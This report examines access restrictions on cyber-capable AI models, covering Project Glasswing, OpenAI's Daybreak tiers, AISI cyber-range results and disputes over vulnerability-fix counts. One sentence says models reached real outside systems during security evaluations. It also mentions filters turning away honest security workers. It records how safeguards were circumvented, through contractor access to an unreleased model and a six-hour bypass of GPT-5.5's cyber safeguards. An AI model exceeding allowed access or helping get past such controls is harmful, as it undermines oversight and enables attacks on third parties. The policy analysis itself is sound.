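# Controlling the spread of dangerous AI cyber tools through access restrictions: options, limits and international cooperation

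## What cyber-capable AI models can do and where access to them can be controlled

Some AI models can find flaws in software and break into computer networks with little or no human help, work that until recently took experienced specialists. Attackers want these models as much as defenders do, so developers and governments have begun to restrict who may use them and for what. The current series of restrictions began in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive work instead of releasing it generally. Other restrictions followed, including identity checks, request filters and export controls, along with arguments between states about who gets access.

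The common purpose of access restrictions is to give defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers cannot yet equal. Defenders can use that period to find and repair flaws, so a restriction's value depends on how long the period lasts and how much repair work they finish in it.

### From a flaw in the code to damage

Nearly all software contains mistakes, most of them harmless. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not want, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it to attack. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take many steps. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures models with ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The attacker first has to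 steer the browser into the faulty code and make it crash. A crash alone is only a nuisance, so the attacker then has to turn it into the ability to read and write the program's memory at will, use that ability to divert the program from its proper instructions, and make it run code of the attacker's choosing, which allows the attacker to hijack the target.

Intruders are rarely after just one machine. From the first one they hijack, they map the network, collect passwords and move to other machines. They can then copy confidential files, encrypt a hospital's records for ransom or shut equipment down. Many attacks need no clever exploit. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations, and most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much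 more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

A defender can break this chain in several places. The best place is the start, by finding the vulnerability before an attacker does and writing a patch, a change to the software that removes it. But a patch protects only the machines it is installed on, so many systems can stay vulnerable long after the patch is written. A zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers, is worse because there is no patch to install. The defender then has to rely on limiting what one hijacked machine can reach and on noticing the intruder in time.

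Defenders and attackers look for software flaws in much the same way. An engineer checking a company's own code reads it, tries to make it fail, and often writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and should be fixed before others. People in the field call this kind of work dual-use. Defenders are already using AI for it. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. He said AI was speeding up both finding and fixing them, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

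Still, equal skill does not give attackers and defenders equal results. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One possible reason is that an attacker loses little if its agent crashes a stranger's server, while a hospital that lets an agent alter its own servers bears the consequences of every mistake.

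### What the tests have found

The fullest public evidence of AI models' cyber capabilities comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models before and after release. Its hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over on its own, planning the attack and recovering when a step fails. The hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for the model to find.

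Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber ranges, the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours and $50 reported in headlines were for its best run. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen models do in its ranges.

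Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of this result. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe the public product. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had automated defences but no security team. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The test is therefore better evidence about spreading through a network from a foothold than about getting in from outside, and it does not show whether a model could work for 15 hours in a live network unnoticed. However, AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

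Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, did not complete Zero Energy. On Doing Life, a new range with real-time antivirus, it finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

Both results look like large advances on what models could do in the spring. The standard test range at the AI Security Institute (AISI) was then The Last Ones, a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April and completing 22 steps on average. The model also solved 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, short exercises in which it breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece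 of text. No model could complete tasks of that level before April 2025. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. By July, CAISI found, the best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps. On ExploitBench, they reached the highest level, running code of their own choosing, for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The Last Ones had a planted route and no active defenders, and AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

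The AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimates how long each task in a set of narrow exercises takes a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from an estimate of eight months made the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above this trend. The exact figure deserves little weight, since only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them. AISI also capped how much text a model could read and write on each task to keep results comparable, which understates what the models can do.

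Simulations leave out complications found in real products. In FrontierCyber, a test by the security firm Irregular, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the challenges graded easy and 39% of those graded hard, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "Elite".

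Who can use AI models for hacking matters as much as how capable the models are. The research organisation RAND gave people eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 to solve difficult capture-the-flag tasks, and both novices and technically trained participants struggled. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security background can now solve all of those tasks in under an hour, provided they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. RAND infers that unskilled attackers will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already. Previously, they needed someone more skilled to write the malicious code, even for publicly known vulnerabilities.

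Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records the objection that the alarm in the spring, including Anthropic's warnings, seemed exaggerated because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The comparison is fair and shows that Mythos Preview was not unique, but it does not show that the model was weak. The results on Zero Energy have since made much of this dispute outdated.

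### Attacks in the wild

In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, although one was expected. In late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers taking a framework written for red teaming, the authorised practice of attacking a client's systems to test them, and using an AI model to run it against victims without their authorisation. Artex, the framework drawing the most attention, was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission.

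The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker lacked, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attacks fell well short of the original research AISI saw on Zero Energy. The attackers were largely using cheap open models or buying access from illegal resellers, and restricting who may sign up for the most advanced model does little to prevent either.

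### Five places to control access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Every other control therefore depends on keeping the weights private, which lets the developer continue to decide who uses the model. Secrecy does not stop a rival from training an equally capable model, and it fails completely if someone steals the weights.

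Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because people download copies and neither the developer nor a government can recover them all. Withdrawing the model later affects only people who choose to comply. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can remove its safeguards. A patch would not help as it does with ordinary software, because the attacker would have to install it.

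The next point where access can be controlled is the hosted service, where the weights stay on computers run by the developer or its cloud partner and users send requests over the internet. Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Anthropic restricts Mythos so that it can watch for dangerous requests and block them. A company that has published its model's weights cannot do that. A host can also close an account or take the whole model offline. But it sees only the requests that reach it, so a reseller who passes on requests from many hidden customers looks like one busy account. The host also cannot control what happens to answers it has already sent, including those a competitor collects to train a copy of the model (a practice called distillation).

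Developers can also check who users are, whom they work for and whether they have a record of honest security work. This keeps out anonymous users and lets a developer trace abuse to a person. But it does not show what a verified user intends, and it fails if an intruder takes over a verified account. Organisations with the most powerful access become attractive targets because of it. The checks also take time and paperwork, which burden small defenders most.

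Developers can also restrict individual requests. They can train a model to refuse some of them, and can add a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. These safeguards can draw fairly fine distinctions, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are partly separate abilities. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, and it set the safeguards to permit some vulnerability work on source code. But no filter can establish whether a request to look for flaws in a piece of code comes from its author or from a thief. Skilled users can also get past the safeguards. AISI needed about six hours of work to do so with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That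 is enough to deter a casual user, but not much of an obstacle to a criminal group with paid staff.

Finally, a developer can control the form of the output. It might run the model itself and give customers only a list of flaws or a finished patch, so that no outsider has a general-purpose tool to misuse. But a precise description of a flaw is already part of an exploit, and a skilled reader or another model can supply the rest. The method also scales badly, since the developer has to do the work for everyone it wants to protect.

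### Differential access

One way for developers to combine these controls is differential access, a 2025 framework for shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. Its premise is that developers consider what harm a capability could do but seldom consider which defenders need it. The framework describes three approaches, ranging from open to closed.

Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model widely, perhaps publishes the weights, and may pay or help important defenders to adopt it. This makes most sense when open models can already do the same things. Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities, and users get different capabilities depending on who they are. Deny by Default limits the most dangerous capabilities to a few selected users under close monitoring. The framework's examples are a system that gives poorly resourced hackers the capabilities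 of a state, and one that finds and exploits flaws too fast for the usual process of reporting and fixing them to keep up.

The choice between the approaches depends on the model's capability, the defender and the goal. Capability runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and the highest score in any area counts, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is a 5. The developer judges the defender by maturity, meaning the ability to adopt the tool and keep it secure, and by criticality, meaning how many others suffer if that defender is compromised. A goal such as "fewer flaws in open-source software" is too vague to identify who should get access, but naming the stage of development or the kind of software narrows the choice to particular people.

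For Manage Access the framework gives a sample scheme in three tiers:

| Tier | Who | What they get | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Keystone" defenders, such as makers of major operating systems, security vendors and software suppliers | The full model with minimal safeguards and extra tools | They can use it well and guard it, and an attack on them would hurt many others |
| 2 | Other trusted actors, such as startups, smaller vendors that protect infrastructure, and security researchers | Reduced safeguards: they may build an exploit to prove a flaw, but not plan a campaign against a named target | They are harder to vet in large numbers and often less secure |
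| 3 | Everyone else | Basic access, with safeguards against dual-use abilities | The default |

Water utilities and hospitals are hard to place in such a table because they matter a great deal but often have few security staff, so giving them a powerful model may achieve little. The framework would still give them high priority and extra support, or reach them through the suppliers that protect them.

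Its main warning is that denying a capability to defenders risks an "offensive overhang", in which attackers obtain the ability elsewhere while the people they attack have neither used it nor prepared for it. The argument depends on attackers having another route, such as an open model, a stolen one or a state's own programme. If they had none, the only harm from denial would be that defenders missed the chance to make some repairs. But open-weight models do give attackers a route, and AISI estimated in July that these trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a restriction keeps defenders out for that long, they lose the head start it was supposed to give them.

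The capability scale leaves developers to judge how far their safeguards lower a model's level, so a company may publicly release a model that would otherwise belong under Deny by Default. The safety of that release then depends on the safeguards. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-6.2 Astra. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk framework, then released it with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users.

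## Project Glasswing: access for selected partners only

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plans to release the model generally. Instead, it gave organisations it had chosen access to the model through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. This is close to what the differential access framework calls Deny by Default.

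### Who got the model, and for what

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. Nine are technology companies: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover their use of the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source groups, giving $2.5 million for security work through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote.

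Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they did not need copies of the weights. They could use it on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to scan source code for vulnerabilities, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Penetration testing involves much the same work for the model as a real attack, so Glasswing relied more on choosing trustworthy partners than on limiting what they could ask the model to do.

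On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries that the first group hardly covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The White House opposed the expansion, while foreign governments were asking for access.

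The main test for membership was how many people depend on an organisation's code. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which it did not specify. A single hospital would not reach the 100 million figure, but a company that writes records software for thousands of hospitals might, and fixing a flaw in that software protects every hospital that installs the patch.

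In October Anthropic moved the partners into Specialized Access, the least restricted of three new tiers for vetted security users.

### The case for a head start

Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. First, it said in May that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model this capable. Second, it wanted the owners of the most important code to repair it before other companies had models of the same class. In June it expected many companies to have them within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

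A developer may have to withhold a dangerous model for safety reasons even if defenders make little use of the head start. The head start is valuable only if defenders use it to make repairs and attackers don't gain access to the restricted model in the meantime. The success of repairs so far has depended a lot on who owns the code.

### Flaws in the partners' own code

Before the launch, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, for 16 years, on a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary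 user complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

The partners then used the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

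The most useful result comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, because it includes fixes as well as discoveries and can be compared with an earlier result. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. This was not a controlled experiment, since the two versions of the browser differ and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

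In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) came with a much larger figure, a claim that partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had produced 5,500 more by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Partners and reviewers had so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical.

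The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation is unreliable because partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to respond. If so, the rest found fewer flaws each.

It is also hard to say how many of these flaws still exist. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German AI news site, points out that flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public records. Outsiders can check Mozilla's work or count the patches in a vendor's release, but they cannot check the total. This private patching probably did more good than any other part of Glasswing, but it has the least public evidence.

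### Flaws in open-source code

The public argument about Glasswing has mostly concerned flaws that Anthropic finds in its own scans of open-source software, which are counted separately from the partners' 10,000 and 129,000 flaws. Anthropic reports these flaws to the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, and tracks the reports on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The dashboard includes flaws found by other Claude models and some found as early as November 2025.

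| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched by a maintainer | 629 |

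Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each entry shows a hash, a short code computed from the description of the flaw, until Anthropic can safely publish the details. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but anyone who later reads the description can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. This partly answers the security writer Bruce Schneier's complaint, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. A hash proves that Anthropic wrote the finding down before revealing it, but not that the flaw is serious or even real.

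VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published the harshest reading of the ledger on 9 November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. The rest were 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported.

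The 217 fixes are about 4% of the findings that reached maintainers. They are 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates, a rate Garrity called "a staggering failure", but a candidate is only a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that Anthropic has not reported.

The dashboard gives a higher figure, 629 patched, or about 12% of the findings reported. It counts every fix that a maintainer released after Anthropic sent the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. Only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, correctly observed that the two records did not match in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. This discrepancy also undermines the most striking claim in the November review, that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months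 while adding nearly 12,000 findings. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released about 208 patches over the same period.

The share of reported flaws with a patch has also grown, but it is still low. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 (6%) had been patched. By November, Anthropic had reported three times as many flaws and the patched share had doubled, which left seven out of eight with no known patch. These flaws are in projects that Anthropic chose to scan because much of the internet runs on them.

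Two other numbers in this dispute show less than they seem to. Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. This may mean that the danger was overstated, as VulnCheck inferred, but it could also mean that maintainers patched the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the project.

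The evidence on severity supports the critics more. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Any count of "serious" flaws based on Claude's own ratings is therefore probably too high.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

A model can search a thousand projects at once, but people still do most of the work that follows. They first triage each finding by reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is a security flaw and judging how bad it is. Anthropic pays six outside firms to do this. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that, as of October, people had reviewed roughly 6,000 of about 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and it identifies human validation as the bottleneck.

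The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November but had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were already known or were duplicates, but Anthropic says that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. This is awkward for a project meant to give defenders a head start, because Anthropic knows of real flaws in other people's software that the people who could fix them do not know about.

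The maintainer then has to write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else. In May, this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies find it easier to repair their own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code with a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can tell its own staff to fix its code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private reporting.

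Since 8 October, maintainers have been able to bypass the triage bottleneck by signing up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends them findings no person has checked. This gets reports out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, which a vast number of programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and left nine undecided. The 94.2% rate describes findings that a firm has checked, whereas these came from the scanner, so they don't really cast doubt on that rate, although VulnCheck thinks they do. They do show how much work the firms had been sparing maintainers.

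KIberblick's own small scanning project offers a contrast. KIberblick checks each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it to maintainers. So far it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is very small and the figures are KIberblick's own, but they are consistent with the idea that checked reports with a demonstration are much more likely to lead to a patch than raw reports.

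Secrecy causes a further delay, this time on purpose. By convention a researcher tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first, so that users have time to update. The delay protects people only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw. With many people running capable models, that is becoming a worse bet. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. (Garrity also reads the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign of rivals getting there first. That looks like a mistake: Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings.)

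In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), the 30-day deadline applies from 2027, and Anthropic introduced it because the risk of rediscovery is growing. A shorter deadline leaves attackers less time to find a flaw independently, but it also gives overloaded volunteers a third of the time to fix the serious ones.

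Finally, users have to install the patch. The dashboard lists a flaw as patched when the maintainer has released a fix, but Anthropic notes that the fix may not be widely installed. Until it is, releasing the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have counted how many machines have the patches.

### Outsiders who got in

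The access restriction on Mythos Preview failed on its first day. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group on Discord, a chat service, had been using the model regularly since 7 April. According to The Next Web, the group collects information about unreleased AI models, and its members proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group got in without a sophisticated attack, by combining one member's access as an outside contractor for Anthropic with a guess about where the model was hosted. According to Fortune (2026), the guess drew on leaked information about Anthropic's habits, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It told Bloomberg it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

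Bloomberg reported no cyberattacks by the group, and no report suggests that anyone obtained the model's weights, so the reported harm was small. But the group still had access two weeks after the launch, even though a developer that hosts its own model can cut users off. The incident became public only because the group talked to a journalist, which an intelligence service with the same access would not have done.

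Partner-only access means trusting everyone who works for a partner or one of its suppliers, and the developer's own contractors. By June, Glasswing included about 200 organisations, some with very large workforces. Strict security requirements for new partners reduce the risk this creates, but they would not have stopped the April intrusion if, as the reports suggest, the intruders got in through one of Anthropic's own vendors.

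### Who should choose the defenders

One objection to Glasswing is that it let a private company decide which defenders get protection first. JPMorganChase, for instance, was the only bank among the launch partners, and other banks had no say in that. The choice could also look odd from a public point of view. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group had Mythos before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and infrastructure.

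Anthropic argues that somebody has to choose who gets access while the safeguards are too weak for a general release. It consulted the US government before the June expansion and has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over this kind of work, but in June Anthropic was still choosing the partners. Its selection test is reasonable, since fixing code that 100 million people depend on helps those people whether or not they were selected themselves. This argument is strong for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, whose software is very widely used, but weaker for a bank, because better security in JPMorganChase's private systems doesn't help another bank's customers.

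The partners may also have gained commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that could not use the model, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were both partners and sellers of access to it. Anthropic benefited too, as Schneier observed when he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic can reply that it committed to sharing what it learned with the whole industry and has offered the scanning tools built for the project to other qualifying security teams, though those tools are worth less without the model. The size of the partners' advantage depends mostly on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models their competitors could already buy.

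Small open-source maintainers were in a different position because many of them lacked time. They could apply for help through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source, and Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support them. But that is small next to the $100 million in credits for using the model, and the credits pay for finding flaws, while maintainers are short of time to fix them. OSS Scanner also does little for the smallest projects. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is limited to established projects with a critical role, typically excludes new ones, and is meant for maintainers who already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Even curl, which is much better organised than most projects, has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because its maintainers could no longer handle the volume privately.

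### Whether the capability was unique

Schneier also rejects the premise that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and other evidence supports him. VulnCheck noted in June that AISLE, another security company, had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks within weeks. Anthropic conceded in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and claimed only that Mythos Preview was better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

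That narrower claim holds up fairly well for April. Extra effort alone can't easily explain Mozilla's tenfold increase, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. So the model seems to have had a real but brief lead, mainly in turning flaws into working attacks.

A short lead weakens one of Anthropic's two reasons and strengthens the other. If other models could soon find and exploit the same flaws, withholding this one kept less from attackers than Anthropic's warnings implied. But repairs also became more urgent, because other people, including some attackers, were going to find those flaws anyway. On that view, the $100 million in credits and the reports to maintainers were worth having even if the restriction gained little time, and Glasswing's main failing was that it funded far more searching than fixing.

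## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: access by verified identity

Two months before Project Glasswing, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now runs under the name Daybreak. Security workers could apply to join, whereas Glasswing was limited to chosen partners. OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for applicants who could show who they were.

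### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI announced the pilot on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cyber work. OpenAI's filters were sending suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, and the company conceded on its *Cyber Safety* page that this could happen to honest security workers. The programme was partly a remedy for this, since those workers could join it to get the newer model back. According to SQ Magazine, individuals could verify their identity online, companies could ask an OpenAI representative to admit a whole team, and researchers who needed fewer restrictions could apply to an invite-only programme.

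On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a plan to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only the highest tiers would get the new model. Two days later, OpenAI named 17 participating companies in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Five of them were also Glasswing launch partners. Seven were banks, compared with one at Glasswing's launch.

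OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber in limited preview on 7 May. The full release came on 23 June, according to *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026). In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By 3 September the programme had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is roughly ten times the number of organisations in Glasswing in June. However, one organisation may have several workspaces, and OpenAI did not say how many of the 2,000 had access to the less restricted tier. In November only a small number of approved customers received the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

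### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) demonstrates the differences with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The public GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered a tool for detecting vulnerable versions instead. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live address, although it could not verify who owned the address, and tested the tool on a local copy.

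Both the classifiers and the model's own training produce these refusals. When OpenAI introduced Blue in August, it removed the classifiers' blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's training as it was. Red provided a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do some kinds of exploit work better.

OpenAI tested both with requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of requests that each version completed:

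| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changed the results for this kind of work, but OpenAI intends it for code review, malware analysis and checking patches, which the test did not measure. A defender who has to prove that a complicated attack works still needs Red. One of OpenAI's sample requests asked for a program that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser, which would help someone steal accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. At that level, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI has judged the customer correctly, rather than on the content of the request.

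As of late November, OpenAI gives this access:

| | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have it | Anyone | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
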